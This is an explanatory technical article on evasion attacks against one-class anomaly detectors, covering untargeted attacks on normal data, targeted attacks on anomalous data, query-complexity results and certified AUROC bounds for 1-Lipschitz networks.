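# Evasion attacks on one-class classifiers: untargeted attacks on normal data and targeted attacks on anomalous data

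## One-class classifiers and the two errors an attacker can cause

A one-class classifier is a machine-learning model that learns what one class of data, the normal class, looks like and rejects whatever does not fit. Engineers also call it an anomaly or novelty detector. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) lists uses for these detectors, including medical diagnosis and detecting card fraud, network intrusion and industrial damage.

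An attacker who can alter the inputs of such a model can try to cause two kinds of error. The attacker can change a normal input until the model rejects it, which is a false alarm, or change an anomalous input until the model accepts it as normal, which is a miss. A false alarm only requires the input to look abnormal in some way, whereas a miss requires it to look like the one class the model has learned.

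A factory that makes metal nuts might photograph every nut and use a model to pick out the ones with a scratch or a dent. It would have plenty of photographs of good nuts but hardly any of bad ones, and nobody could list in advance every way a nut can go wrong. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) calls this the cold-start problem and, like most work on factory inspection, fits the model on images of good products alone.

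An ordinary multi-class classifier trains on examples of every class and learns the boundaries between them. A one-class classifier trains only on normal data. As *One-Class Classification* (Perera, Oza and Patel, 2021) explains, it learns a region that encloses that data, and its designers can only hope that everything else falls outside. Ruff and colleagues define the ideal region as the smallest region C for which P(C) ≥ 1 − α, where P is the probability distribution of normal data and α is the false alarm rate that the operator will tolerate. With α = 0.01, that is the smallest region that holds at least 99% of good nuts. A large enough ball would enclose the good nuts, but it is hard to make the region tight enough to exclude bad nuts when there are none to check against.

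### How detectors compute an anomaly score

Most detectors reduce an input x to one number, the anomaly score s(x). Papers differ on its sign. The formulas below follow the convention of Ruff and colleagues, in which a higher score means a more anomalous input.

Some detectors draw an explicit boundary around the data. Support vector data description (SVDD) finds the smallest sphere that holds most of the training points. Its score is ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R², where φ maps the input to a feature space, c is the centre of the sphere and R is its radius, so points outside the sphere score above zero. The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) instead uses a flat surface to separate the data from the origin of the feature space by the widest possible margin. Its score is ρ − ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, where w gives the direction of the surface and ρ its offset, so inputs on the origin's side score above zero.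 Both methods take φ from a kernel, a fixed function that measures how similar two inputs are, and they are equivalent with the common Gaussian kernel. Fixed kernels work poorly on complex, high-dimensional data such as photographs, so Deep SVDD learns φ by training a neural network to pull normal data towards the centre. In its simpler version, the score is the squared distance ‖φ(x) − c‖². The network can meet the training objective uselessly by mapping every input to c. Perera and colleagues report that the method's inventors avoided this by fixing the centre before training and leaving out the network's bias terms.

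An autoencoder scores an image by its reconstruction error and has no explicit boundary. An encoder E compresses the image into a short code, and a decoder D rebuilds the image from that code, so the score is s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖². Training on good nuts makes the rebuilt images resemble the originals. Because the code is too short to carry every detail, it comes to hold what good nuts have in common, and a scratch should be missing from the rebuilt image. This can fail even without an attacker. Perera and colleagues note that if the normal class is varied enough, the autoencoder learns generic filters that rebuild all kinds of images well, including anomalies.

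Nearest-neighbour detectors store examples and compare new inputs with them. PatchCore, the method of Roth and colleagues, passes each good image through a network that had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. It takes features from the middle layers of that network, one vector for each small patch of the image, and collects the vectors of all good images in a memory bank M. The bank grows quickly. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), which still takes PatchCore as its baseline, counts 784 patches per image and some 200,000 vectors for a typical product with 200 to 300 training images. PatchCore thins the bank to a subset that covers the same ground; a 1% bank would keep about 2,000 vectors. For a new image with patches P(x), the basic score is

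s*(x) = max over p in P(x) of ( min over m in M of ‖p − m‖ ).

The detector matches each patch to its nearest neighbour in the bank, and the patch with the worst match sets the score of the whole image, so one scratched patch is enough to flag a nut as anomalous. The full method then raises the score somewhat if the matching bank entry is itself rare.

### Threshold, false alarm, miss and AUROC

The model flags x as anomalous if its score s(x) is above a threshold τ. Flagging a good nut is a false alarm, or type I error, and failing to flag a scratched one is a miss, or type II error. Raising τ leads to fewer false alarms but more misses, and the right balance depends on the application. A clinic that screens for disease may accept many false alarms to avoid a miss. A card company that freezes accounts automatically may want fewer false alarms, because each one angers a customer.

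Since the consequences of these errors vary, researchers mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which covers all thresholds at once. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the false alarm rate. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. Suppose four good nuts score 10, 14, 19 and 31, and three scratched nuts score 24, 37 and 45, which gives 12 pairs of a good and a scratched nut. The scratched nut at 24 outscores three of the good ones, and the other two scratched nuts outscore all four, so the detector orders 11 of the 12 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.92. At a threshold of 28, it makes one false alarm (the good nut at 31) and one miss (the scratched nut at 24).

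Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the mix of good and bad inputs, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. Ruff and colleagues caution that the measure can look too favourable on highly imbalanced test sets. It also measures performance only on the inputs in the test. In 2021 PatchCore reached an AUROC of up to 0.996 on MVTec AD, a benchmark of 15 factory products and materials, but nobody had altered those images to mislead it.

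### Evasion attacks

Biggio and Roli (2018), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, separate attacks by what the attacker can change. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data, for instance by adding photographs of scratched nuts to the good set. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters only the trained model's inputs. The attacks on normal data and on anomalous data are both evasion attacks.

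An attack's strength depends heavily on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the score responds to a small change in each pixel. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes several degrees of black-box access to image classifiers. The attacker may train a substitute model and hope that attacks on it also work on the real one, may query the real model and read its numerical outputs, or may see only its final decisions, which at the factory means whether a nut passed. White-box tests come closest to the worst case, so they are the natural starting point for judging a defence.

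Attack studies also limit the size of the change with a perturbation budget ε, the largest distance allowed between the original x and the altered x′, written ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The budget is hard to interpret without knowing which norm measures the distance. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels changed, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, observe that the ℓ∞ norm often suits images because it does not depend on their resolution. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. A result at one budget can mislead, since Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of two defences can change as ε grows. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting performance against rising attack strength.

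The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). For a one-class classifier and an ℓ∞ budget it repeats the step

x₍t+1₎ = Π( x₍t₎ + y · η · sign ∇s(x₍t₎) ),

where ∇s is the gradient of the anomaly score, η is the step size, and y is +1 for a normal input and −1 for an anomalous one. The attack starts at the original input or at a random point near it. Each step nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the score, or lowers it if y = −1. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has strayed beyond the budget, and a further clip keeps pixel values in their legal range. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) applies this scheme to autoencoders, with gradient ascent on the reconstruction error for normal images and descent for anomalous ones. PGD only approximates the best attack within the budget. A detector that withstands it may still fall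 to another method, particularly if the detector's design makes its gradients uninformative.

How the score is computed also affects how hard each attack is. PatchCore takes the maximum over patches, so an attack on a good nut only has to push one patch above the threshold, while an attack on a scratched nut has to bring every patch that exceeds the threshold back below it.

To see how each attack changes the figures for the seven nuts, suppose that an attack moves every score it affects by 12 points and the threshold stays at 28.

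| Inputs attacked | Good nuts | Scratched nuts | False alarms | Misses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 14, 19, 31 | 24, 37, 45 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.92 |
| Normal only | 22, 26, 31, 43 | 24, 37, 45 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Anomalous only | 10, 14, 19, 31 | 12, 25, 33 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Both (two-sided attack) | 22, 26, 31, 43 | 12, 25, 33 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |

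The two one-sided attacks produce the same AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how the two groups rank against each other. But the attack on normal data makes the factory scrap good nuts, while the attack on anomalous data makes it ship scratched ones. An AUROC under attack is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also states which inputs the attacker altered. Attacking both groups pushes the ranking below chance, although neither one-sided attack does so alone.

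### Targeted and untargeted attacks

The words "targeted" and "untargeted" come from work on classifiers with many classes. Dong and colleagues define an untargeted attack on an input with true class y as one that succeeds if the classifier outputs anything other than y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a particular class y* that the attacker chose beforehand. With ten classes, an attacker who starts from a picture of a cat can choose between one untargeted attack and nine targeted ones. An untargeted attack usually moves the input toward the nearest wrong class.

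An attacker can't choose between untargeted and targeted attacks on a one-class classifier, because the input's true class determines which is possible. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) state in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* that normal data allow only untargeted attacks, which make an input look less like the normal class, and that anomalous data allow only targeted attacks.

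A one-class classifier learns only the normal class and labels everything that does not fit it "anomalous", so an attacker has no learned anomalous class to imitate. Untargeted and targeted attacks therefore differ, although the distinction disappears at the level of output labels, since the model has only two and leaving one means entering the other.

### Other names for the same two attacks

Several older sets of terms describe these two attacks, but they don't correspond exactly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) uses "false positive attack" for an attack that makes a model classify a negative input as positive, and "false negative attack" for the reverse. Which of these is the attack on normal data depends on which class is called positive. In a test for anomalies, the anomaly is positive, so the attack on normal data is a false positive attack. Perera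 and colleagues and Lau and colleagues call the normal class positive, which makes the same attack a false negative attack.

Security researchers classify attacks by the harm they do. Biggio and Roli define an integrity violation as one that evades detection without disrupting normal operation, and an availability violation as one that disrupts the system for its legitimate users. By these definitions, a scratched nut that passes inspection would be an integrity violation, and a flood of false alarms that stops the production line would be an availability violation. However, their summary table of attacks lists evasion only under integrity and leaves the cell for test-time attacks on availability empty. This may be because early security research, as Li and colleagues recount, started with a malicious sample, such as a spam email, and altered it until it passed as legitimate, which is the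 attack on anomalous data.

The two vocabularies match only if the anomalies are what the operator wants to catch. Lau and colleagues study a camera that recognises drones, with drones as the normal class. A smuggler who disguises a drone so that the camera no longer recognises it has attacked normal data, but the attack is an integrity violation because the drone evades detection.

| | Attack on normal data | Attack on anomalous data |
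|---|---|---|
| Change in anomaly score | Up | Down |
| Error at the threshold | False alarm | Miss |
| Multi-class term | Untargeted | Targeted, at the normal class |
| If "positive" means anomalous | False positive attack | False negative attack |
| If "positive" means normal | False negative attack | False positive attack |
| Security violation, if anomalies are the threat | Availability | Integrity |

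In an older sense used in security taxonomies, a "targeted" attack aims at a specific set of samples, such as those of one user, while an "indiscriminate" attack aims at any sample. Biggio and Roli keep that meaning and use "error-specific" and "error-generic" for what multi-class papers call targeted and untargeted. However, a diagram they reproduce from earlier work has the label "targeted" over its error-specific panel and "indiscriminate" over its error-generic panel. An attack can be targeted in the older sense and untargeted in the sense of Lau and colleagues, for example when a saboteur makes the factory reject only the nuts of one supplier.

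## Formal analysis: why modelling one class changes the attacker's goals

The rule that attacks on normal data can only be untargeted, and attacks on anomalous data only targeted, comes from counting the wrong answers an attacker can aim for. Lau and colleagues state this rule as a principle, without proof. Whether the rule means anything for a detector with only two output labels depends on the shape of the region the detector accepts and how much the attacker knows about that region.

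### Counting the goals

An attacker facing a classifier with K classes has K − 1 targeted goals and one untargeted goal. When K = 2, there is only one wrong class, so the targeted and untargeted goals are the same.

The number of possible attack goals changes when a model describes K classes and rejects any input that fits none of them. An attacker can move an input from a described class towards any of the other K − 1 classes, or just away from its own. An input from outside the described classes can be moved towards any of the K, but it has no described class to move away from. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, attacked image classifiers with pictures unlike anything in the training data. They used only targeted attacks, partly because an untargeted attack is hard to define for pictures that have no true label.

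| Classes the model describes | Targeted goals for an input from a described class | Targeted goals for an input from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row shows the one-class rule. An attack on a good nut has no target, while an attack on a scratched nut can only target "good nut". The label "anomalous" is not a target, because a scratched nut and a photograph of a cat can have the same high score. An attacker who raises the score therefore cannot choose what the input comes to resemble.

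### One objective with two signs

Both attacks nevertheless fit a single formula. The attacker looks for the perturbation

δ* = argmax over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · s(x + δ),

where y is the sign from the PGD step, +1 for a normal input and −1 for an anomalous one. The attack succeeds if it carries the score across the threshold τ.

Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, apply this formula beyond autoencoders, to the score of a transformer network that inspects factory and medical images. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) states that the attacker must have the network, the score function and the true label of the image. The label is necessary because it sets the sign. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) tests the two signs separately.

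The shared formula also helps defenders, because a guaranteed limit on how far the score can move within the attacker's budget protects against both attacks that raise it and attacks that lower it.

### The objection from binary classification

If the two attacks differ only by a sign, calling one targeted and the other untargeted needs some justification. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) argue that targeted and untargeted attacks are the same for binary classifiers, and they give "anomalous or not" as an example of a binary output. Lowering the probability of the current class raises the probability of the only other class by the same amount.

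The objection matters in practice to attackers who build their attack on a substitute model and need it to transfer to the real one. Rosenberg and colleagues cite work on large multi-class models in which untargeted attacks transferred easily, while targeted ones rarely kept their target label. If the objection holds in full, this difference should vanish for anomaly detectors, and an attack that makes a scratched nut look normal should transfer as easily as one that makes a good nut look anomalous.

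The objection is correct about outputs. For a fixed detector and threshold, "leave the accepted region" and "enter the rejected region" describe the same set of altered inputs. Any distinction between the two goals must come from the shapes of the regions or the knowledge needed to reach them.

*Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification and its Applications in Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Seck and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two kinds of boundary with different shapes. An ordinary linear classifier uses a flat surface to divide the space into two unbounded halves, and swapping their labels changes nothing essential, whereas a region that encloses the normal data is not interchangeable with its outside. The paper introduces a "closing number", which measures how readily a type of unit can form a closed region. In n dimensions, the number is n + 1 for units that split the space in half, n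 for units that accept a flat slab, and 1 for units that accept the neighbourhood of a point. In the plane, it takes three straight cuts to enclose a triangle, but a single circle is already closed.

The defender's position is also asymmetric. Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data. In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, y is always +1 during this training because the training set contains no anomalies. Although the formula allows both signs of y, this defender can train only against attacks on normal data.

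### A ball in 100 dimensions

In this invented example, a detector accepts every point within distance 10 of the origin in a 100-dimensional space. A normal point at distance 9.5 from the origin and an anomaly at distance 10.5 are both 0.5 from the boundary.

With the score s(x) = ‖x‖² − 100, the gradient is 2x, which points away from the centre. An attacker who knows the gradient moves the normal point outwards, or the anomaly inwards, by just over 0.5. Both attacks require a perturbation of the same size, so the objection holds.

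Now suppose that the attacker knows nothing about the detector and takes a step of length t in a random direction. If the point starts at distance r from the centre, its new distance r′ satisfies

r′² = r² + t² + 2rtu,

where u is the cosine of the angle between the step and the outward direction. In high dimensions u is almost always close to zero. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) notes the underlying fact that most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever direction one takes as the pole. In 100 dimensions u has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so a random step is nearly perpendicular to the outward direction.

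With t = 4, the two calculations are as follows:

- The normal point leaves if 90.25 + 16 + 76u > 100, that is, if u > −0.082. This cut-off is 0.82 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability is about 79%.
- The anomaly enters if 110.25 + 16 + 84u ≤ 100, that is, if u ≤ −0.3125. This cut-off is more than three standard deviations below the mean, and the probability is about 0.1% (0.07% from the exact distribution of u).

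The difference comes from the term t². A perpendicular step always increases the distance from the centre, which helps the normal point leave the ball and hinders the anomaly from entering it. Longer steps widen the gap. At t = 8 the normal point leaves more than 99.9% of the time. The anomaly's chance of entering never exceeds about 0.1% at any step length, because a straight line from the anomaly meets the ball only if u is below −0.305.

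| Step | Normal point leaves | Anomaly enters |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 0.5, along the gradient | Always | Always |
| Random, length 4, ball in 100 dimensions | 79% | 0.1% |
| Random, length 4, ball in 2 dimensions | 53% | 40% |
| Random, length 4, flat boundary in 100 dimensions | 11% | 11% |

The asymmetry depends on both a curved boundary and many dimensions. It is modest in two dimensions and disappears if the boundary is flat at the same distance of 0.5.

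Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove in *Robustness of classifiers* that if the boundary is flat enough, a random perturbation has to be about √d times as long as the shortest successful one, where d is the number of dimensions. In the example, that would be a length of about 5 for both points. They define curvature as one over the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its worst point, which gives 0.1 here. The theorem requires a curvature of at most 0.2 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.004, even with the most generous value of a further constant, so the example's boundary is at least 25 times too curved for it to apply.

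Their experiments give the objection some support, because the flat-boundary estimates closely matched several state-of-the-art image networks. But those networks separated many classes, and nothing in their training required a boundary to close around one class. Experiments on each attack are needed to measure the asymmetry in trained one-class detectors.

The example also shows how little knowledge the targeted attack needs. Suppose the attacker has one other normal point b, also 9.5 from the centre. In high dimensions its direction will be nearly perpendicular to that of the anomaly a, so the distance between them is about √(110.25 + 90.25) = 14.2. After a fraction λ of the way from a to b, the squared distance from the centre is

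(1 − λ)² × 110.25 + λ² × 90.25,

which falls to 100 at λ = 0.049. A step of 0.69 towards b is enough, against 0.5 for an attacker with the full gradient. The untargeted attack needs no information if the budget is generous. The targeted attack needs a direction, but a single example of the normal class supplies one. In the factory, that example could be a photograph of a good nut.

### How many queries each attack needs

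An attacker who can submit inputs and see whether the detector accepts them has less information than one who has the gradient, but more than one who steps at random. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) analyse this case in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, for classifiers in which one of the two regions is convex. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. They include anomaly detectors with spherical boundaries in this family, since a ball is convex.

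Their attacker wants to disguise a particular anomalous input, such as a spam email. The attacker knows one accepted example and one rejected one, may query any point, and succeeds by finding an accepted input whose distance from the original is within a factor 1 + γ of the minimum. The question is how the number of queries required grows with the number of features D.

If the normal region is convex, a randomised search succeeds with high probability after roughly D⁵ queries, for every ℓp distance with p ≥ 1. The algorithm guesses a distance C and tests whether the accepted region comes within C of the anomalous input. It collects sample points by walking randomly through the region, using queries to stay inside. If no sample is close enough, it cuts the region through the middle of the samples and discards the part that faces away from the target. Each cut removes at least about a third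 of the volume, so the search soon either finds a close enough point or leaves a region too small to be likely to contain one. The attacker then adjusts the guess and repeats. Each round takes about D samples with D³ steps per sample, and there are about D rounds, which gives D⁵. In 100 dimensions this is ten billion queries before constants and logarithms, so a factory would notice the attack even though the number of queries is polynomial in D.

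If the complement of the normal region is convex, the attacker starts inside a convex region and has to get out. The number of queries this takes depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ1 distance adds up the changes to all features, so with D features, the points within distance C of the start form a diamond with 2 × D corners, each reached by changing a single feature. If all the corners lie inside the convex region, so does the rest of the diamond. The attacker can therefore rule out every escape within distance C with 2 × D queries, or 200 in 100 dimensions. An improved version of the search keeps the total number of queries close to the theoretical minimum.

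Under the ℓ2 distance this shortcut fails because a ball has no corners. Nelson and colleagues prove that in the worst case any algorithm needs at least

( (1 + γ)² / ((1 + γ)² − 1) )^((D − 2)/2)

queries. For D = 100, that is more than 10³⁷ queries to come within 10% of the minimum cost, and about 1.3 million to come within a factor of two. They prove exponential growth for the ℓ∞ distance as well, for any γ below 1.

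These theorems concern the attack on anomalous data, but they depend only on whether the attacker starts inside or outside the convex region. Swapping the two labels turns them into results about the attack on normal data.

| | Normal region convex | Complement convex |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on anomalous data | About D⁵ queries for any ℓp with p ≥ 1 | Roughly proportional to D for ℓ1, exponential for ℓ2 |
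| Attack on normal data | Roughly proportional to D for ℓ1, exponential for ℓ2 | About D⁵ queries for any ℓp with p ≥ 1 |

When a detector encloses its normal data, the difficulty of an attack without gradients depends on the budget as well as on the direction. With random steps in the ball, leaving was easy and entering almost impossible, but in the ℓ2 results leaving takes exponentially many queries and entering does not. Leaving is harder in the ℓ2 results because the attacker must find nearly the shortest way out, whereas a random step of length 4 usually gets the normal point out but is eight times longer than necessary. Entering becomes tractable because the attacker starts with an accepted example.

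The exponential bound also covers the convex region that is worst for the attacker, and a ball is far easier to evade. An attacker who knew that the region was a ball could find 101 points on its surface, compute the centre and move directly away from it. Nelson and colleagues add that real attackers may get noisy answers and can submit only real objects, such as emails, instead of arbitrary points in feature space.

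### Why real detectors depart from the ball

A ball-shaped accepted region is meant to match the normal class, and an anomaly twice as far from its boundary needs a perturbation twice as long to be accepted. But trained detectors can also accept inputs far from the normal class.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove this for the simplest reconstruction method, principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the few directions in which the training data vary most and rebuilds every input from those directions alone. If the columns of the matrix V hold these directions, the reconstruction of a row vector x, measured from the mean of the data, is xVVᵀ. Now take any input of the form a = cVᵀ, where c is a vector of coefficients. Since VᵀV is the identity matrix,

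aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a.

The reconstruction is perfect and the anomaly score is zero, however large c is. An attacker can start at the edge of the training data and move outwards along these directions to place a as far as desired from every normal example. The accepted region is still convex, so the query results still apply, but it is an unbounded slab that does not enclose the normal data. The same proof covers autoencoders with only linear layers, because at their optimum they learn the same directions.

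For non-linear autoencoders, the evidence is mostly experimental. Bouman and Heskes point out that many networks use ReLU units, whose output is zero below a threshold and grows linearly above it. Beyond the edge of the data, no more units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one and can still reconstruct inputs far from the data. Networks with smooth sigmoid units are less prone to this, although one that had learned two separate clusters also reconstructed points between them fairly well.

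They then trained an autoencoder that encoded each image of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 as two numbers, and searched the space of codes. One code far from those of the training digits produced an image that resembled none of the three. That image's reconstruction error was 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training image had an error of 8.47. An autoencoder for the digits 0 and 1 accepted a blend of the two shapes with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a training image was 1.61.

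The effect did not appear in every run. It depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and in some runs the region of low error vanished in one pass through the training data and returned in the next. Without anomalies to test on, an operator cannot reliably tell whether a trained network shows the effect. These experiments also built their anomalies from scratch. They show that the accepted region can be larger than the normal class, but an attacker who can make only small changes to an image of a scratched nut needs part of that region to lie close to that image.

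The attacks of Sehwag and colleagues are relevant here because they started from given images and limited how much each image could change. The classifiers had learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Sehwag and colleagues attacked ODIN, a detector that rejects an input if the classifier's adjusted confidence is low. Its threshold let 95% of genuine CIFAR-10 images through, and it caught more than 78% of the unmodified images from every outside dataset. They then applied PGD to the outside images.

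| Starting images | Missed by ODIN, change of up to 8 of 255 brightness steps | Missed by ODIN, up to 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from the internet | 81.6% | 98.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | 68.8% | 97.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 72.6% | 99.8% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% |

An input's distance from the normal data was evidently a poor guide to how hard it was to disguise. A change of 16 brightness steps was almost always enough to make the system confidently accept a handwritten digit, even though a digit looks nothing like a photograph of a frog or a lorry. If the accepted region were ball-shaped, inputs so far away would need much larger changes. Noise was mostly rejected, though this depended on the network behind the detector. Against another detector, whose classifier had learned to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs, noise passed about 21% of the time and digits only about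 5%.

Attacks could even benefit from starting far from the known classes. Against an adversarially trained classifier, attacks that began from ordinary CIFAR-10 images reached their target class 22.9% of the time, compared with 87.9% for attacks that began from random noise. The adversarial training had used only inputs from the known classes. All these systems modelled ten classes, which gave the attacker ten accepted regions to aim at, so the percentages do not carry over directly to a one-class detector.

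### Where the two-goal rule bends

A system that accepts several normal classes and tells them apart gives the attacker more than two goals, as the count for K classes implies. Sehwag and colleagues could target any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with an outside image, and sometimes deliberately chose the least likely one. They also made custom signs and logos that a traffic-sign classifier misclassified as real signs, where it matters a great deal which sign the car detects. If the system reports only "normal" or "anomalous", there is again only one target, although the accepted region may have several parts and the attacker can aim for the nearest.

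Detectors that name the type of anomaly also give the attacker more possible goals. Rosenberg and colleagues define a label-targeted attack as one that maximises the probability of a specific class other than the one predicted for the original input, and this definition applies whenever the output includes named faults. If an inspection system sorts nuts into good, scratched and bent, an attacker can make it classify a good nut as bent, which is a targeted attack on normal data. The attacker can also make it classify a scratched nut as bent. An AUROC for normal against anomalous inputs would not register this second error, because it is neither a false alarm nor a miss.

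Some inspection systems locate faults with an anomaly map, which gives each pixel a score. Nafez and colleagues extend the signed attack to these maps by giving each pixel its own sign, +1 where the surface is normal and −1 where it is anomalous. In effect, the attacker tries to find a perturbation δ of the image x that increases the sum over all pixels of Yᵢⱼ · Mᵢⱼ(x + δ), where M is the map and Y holds the signs. On a scratched nut, one perturbation has to raise the scores of the clean metal and lower those of the scratch within the same budget. The image undergoes both attacks at once, so its overall label no longer determines the direction. An attacker could also aim for a particular false map, for example one that shows the scratch on the wrong side of the nut. If the system marks each of N pixels as normal or anomalous, there are 2^N − 1 possible wrong maps.

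The rule is also less strict when the designers train on some known anomalies. Lau and colleagues did this in the same study in which they state the rule, training their detector on drones and on birds and airliners as examples to reject. Such a model has learned some of what an anomaly looks like, so an attacker can give a drone the features of a bird instead of only making it less like a drone. To study which features the detector used, the researchers assigned new labels to images at random and ran a targeted attack towards each label, including "not a drone".

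Even when a model is trained with known anomalies, whether the two attacks are symmetric depends on the shape of its boundary. Lau, Seck and colleagues warn that a classifier which merely splits the space between normal data and known anomalies leaves an unlimited region on the normal side, where new kinds of anomaly may fall. Its boundary is close to the flat one in the example, where random steps succeed equally often in both directions. The drone detector's design instead favours a closed boundary around the drones, so the asymmetry seen with the ball can persist even though the model has seen anomalies.

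## Guaranteed bounds: how far a limited attack can change the ranking

A certificate is a proof that no attack within the budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. For one-class classifiers, the simplest way to get one is to limit how fast the anomaly score can change as the input changes.

### A score that cannot change faster than its input

Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, built such a detector around the signed distance function. Written so that higher means more anomalous, this function gives a point outside the normal region its distance from the boundary, and a point inside minus that distance. Moving a point by some length cannot change its distance from the boundary by more than that length, so

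|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

A function with this property is 1-Lipschitz.

Nobody knows the true boundary of a class of photographs, so a neural network has to approximate the function. An ordinary network's score can change very steeply with its input. On five two-dimensional toy datasets, Béthune and colleagues found maximum slopes ranging from at least 27 to at least 1,421. At a slope of 1,421, a perturbation of 0.01 could shift the score by about 14.

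Their own network is 1-Lipschitz by construction. Each layer multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects without stretching, and then sorts the values within small groups. Neither operation can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network can't either. The limit on the score therefore holds even if training goes badly. Training only determines how well the score separates normal data from anomalies.

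Since there are no real anomalies to train on, the method generates points outside the normal region. It starts from random pixel values, which almost never form an image of the normal class. Such noise is too easy to reject, so the method follows the network's gradient to move each point towards the current boundary, stopping a random fraction of the way. The network then learns to separate normal examples (y = +1) from generated points (y = −1) by minimising the average of

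λ · max(0, m + y · s(x)) + y · s(x).

The first term, weighted by λ, penalises points on the wrong side of the boundary or within a margin m of it. The second term lowers the scores of normal points and raises the scores of outside points as far as the 1-Lipschitz limit allows. The updated network then generates new outside points, and the cycle repeats. Béthune and colleagues prove that if the generated points fill everything outside the normal region except a gap of 2m, the best possible network matches the signed distance function up to a shift of m.

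### From scores to the ranking

The limit on single scores implies a limit on the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that the gap s(z) − s(x) is positive for a randomly drawn normal input x and anomalous input z.

1. An attack on x with an ℓ2 budget of ε can raise its score to at most s(x) + ε.
2. An attack on z with the same budget can lower its score to no less than s(z) − ε.
3. Together, the two attacks close the gap by at most 2ε.
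4. Every pair whose gap exceeds 2ε therefore stays in the right order.

The AUROC under a two-sided attack is then at least

P( s(z) − s(x) > 2ε ),

which Béthune and colleagues call the certified AUROC. If p is the probability density of normal scores and F the cumulative distribution of anomalous scores, this equals

∫ p(t) · (1 − F(t + 2ε)) dt.

Both forms need only the scores of unaltered inputs, so computing the certificate takes no longer than computing an ordinary AUROC. The formula printed in the paper shifts the scores in the wrong direction, so its guarantee would improve as the attacker's budget grows. The reported results correctly fall as the budget grows.

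Suppose a 1-Lipschitz detector produced the scores of the seven nuts in the opening example, and the budget is 12. Of the 12 pairs, 11 have a positive gap, but only four have a gap above 24. The certified AUROC is therefore 4/12, or 0.33, the same value to which the two-sided attack in that example reduced the AUROC.

### Attacks on one side only

Béthune and colleagues derive the bound only for attacks on both groups. The one-sided version is an inference from their result and does not appear in their paper. If the attacker alters only normal inputs, s(x) can rise by ε while s(z) stays where it is. If the attacker alters only anomalous inputs, s(z) can fall by ε while s(x) stays. Either way the gap closes by at most ε, and the AUROC is at least

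P( s(z) − s(x) > ε ).

The one-sided guarantee at radius ε equals the two-sided guarantee at radius ε/2. For the nuts, eight of the 12 gaps exceed 12, so the guarantee is 0.67 for a one-sided attack with a budget of 12 or a two-sided attack with a budget of 6.

The same conversion applies to the results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Béthune and colleagues treated each digit in turn as the normal class and tested against the other nine. The table gives the mean AUROC as a percentage, so chance is 50. Where the paper doesn't report a result for the exact radius, the table gives a range based on the neighbouring results.

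| ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed if both sides are attacked | Guaranteed if one side is attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| 8/255 | 93.2 | 93.2 to 95.5 |
| 16/255 | 89.9 | 93.2 |
| 36/255 | 78.4 | 78.4 to 89.9 |
| 72/255 | 57.5 | 78.4 |
| 144/255 | At most 57.5 | 57.5 |

The bound is the same for attacks on normal data and attacks on anomalous data, so it cannot show which are easier in practice. Real attacks may fall short of the bound by different amounts in the two cases. This difference would be small for a white-box attacker facing a perfectly learned signed distance function, because the function's slope is 1 almost everywhere and following the gradient changes the score by the full amount the bound allows in either direction.

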